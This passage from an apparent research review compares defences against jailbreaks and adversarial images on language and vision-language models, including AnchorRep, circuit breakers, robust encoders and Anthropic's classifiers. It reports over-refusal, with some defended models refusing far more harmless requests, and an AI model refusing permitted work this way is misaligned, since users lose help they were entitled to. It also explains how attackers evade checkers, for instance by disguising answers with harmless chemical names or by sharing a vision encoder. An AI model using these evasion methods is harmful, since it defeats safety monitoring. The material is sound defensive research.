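In a test of 2,000 text attacks made on 20 source models, transferred attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on any of five defended models. On Mistral, the overall success rate fell from 36% to about 1%. The Llama 3 result is weak evidence that defending the model helped, because Llama 3 resisted nearly all the attacks even before it was defended.

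AnchorRep had modest side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.5 points. On one test of harmless requests that sound risky, refusal rates changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points, although one model's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points on another such test.

Circuit breakers also stopped nearly all the transferred attacks, but they made 77.1% of Llama 3's answers to harmless requests incoherent, and 22.1% of Mistral's. Wertheizer and colleagues point out that tests counting only refusals miss this problem. However, the 77.1% comes from harmless requests that sound risky, and the same Llama 3 model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, so the damage to everyday use is probably much smaller.

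The best objection to AnchorRep is that transfer also fell to zero without the CKA loss. The loss did seem to reduce unnecessary refusals, because Mistral's refusals of harmless requests rose by 32.4 percentage points without it and only 4.1 points with it. But this benefit depends on careful tuning, since those refusals rose by 76.4 points when the researchers gave the loss about a quarter of its chosen weight and by 49.0 points when they doubled the weight.

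Direct attacks on input vectors still succeeded 40 to 88% of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models. An attack that rephrases requests succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3 with the defence, compared with 50% without it.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested only language models, so AnchorRep's effect on jailbreak images is unknown. Like the attacks that still succeed against AnchorRep, jailbreak images act through the vectors that enter the language model. They therefore resemble those attacks more than the text attacks AnchorRep stopped, although an attacker who can only change pixels has less control over the vectors.

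### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use another system to check its conversations. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system of this kind reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less compute. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations, scores every conversation as the model writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

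In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic says it requires about 1% more computation. The new design accounts for only part of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged 0.073%.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts looking for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only one method produced detailed answers to more than five, and none to all eight.

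Testers of the older design found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of yielding one or none. The test therefore shows that the new system is hard to break, but provides only weak evidence that it is harder to break than the old one.

The main weakness of these classifiers is that an attacker can get the model to disguise its answer, for example by using harmless names for dangerous chemicals. Checking the request alongside the answer makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Disguising answers can also make them worse. Two jailbreaks that did this reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

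The published tests don't cover jailbreak images, but a classifier that reads the answer should help against them. The harmful text still appears in the answer when the request comes through an image, and pixels can't mislead a classifier that receives only text. The probe is more exposed because it reads activations that the image can change. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's answers, but Schwinn and Geisler's result is a reason for caution.

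### A second opinion on the image

Classifiers that screen answers for harmful content don't help much against recognition attacks. If a model describes a knife as a bowl of fruit, the description contains nothing harmful to detect. The classifier has to examine the image itself, and it may misidentify the knife too.

An adversarial image is most likely to fool both the model and its checker when they have the same vision encoder. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the choice of encoder mainly determined whether an attack transferred, and sharing a language model didn't make transfer more likely. A checker with a new language model but the same frozen encoder would receive the same corrupted vectors. A probe inside the model would have the same problem, because it reads activations computed from those vectors.

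Combining different kinds of checkers can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two external classifiers, and used less compute. Earlier evidence showed that models from different companies can make correlated errors, so how a checker works may matter more than who made it.

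A developer could try to detect adversarial images by comparing descriptions from two VLMs, one with an ordinary encoder and one with a robust encoder. *VEAttack*'s results suggest that images made on ordinary CLIP would ruin the first description but leave the second almost unchanged, so the two would disagree. Images made on TeCoA, a robust encoder, would ruin both. The two wrong descriptions might still disagree if the attack was untargeted, but a targeted attacker would try to make them match.

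### Which defence suits which attack

| Defence | Recognition attacks | Jailbreak images | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image | Cuts the strongest attack's success by about a fifth | No transfer results in these studies | Probably some fine detail |
| Robust encoder | Blocks most images made on ordinary CLIP, but not those made on related robust encoders | Less toxic text under direct attack | Some accuracy, especially in reading text, and expensive training |
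| Circuit breakers | Not designed for them | 84% less compliance in one direct test | Incoherent answers to some harmless requests |
| AnchorRep | Not designed for them | Untested | Careful tuning and some extra refusals |
| Classifiers that check answers | Little help, because a wrong description looks harmless | Should help, but published tests use text | About 1% more computing and a few wrongly blocked answers |

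A developer who wants protection from both kinds of attack could combine a robust encoder with a classifier that checks answers. The two should complement each other because one acts on the input and the other on the output, but none of these studies tested them together.
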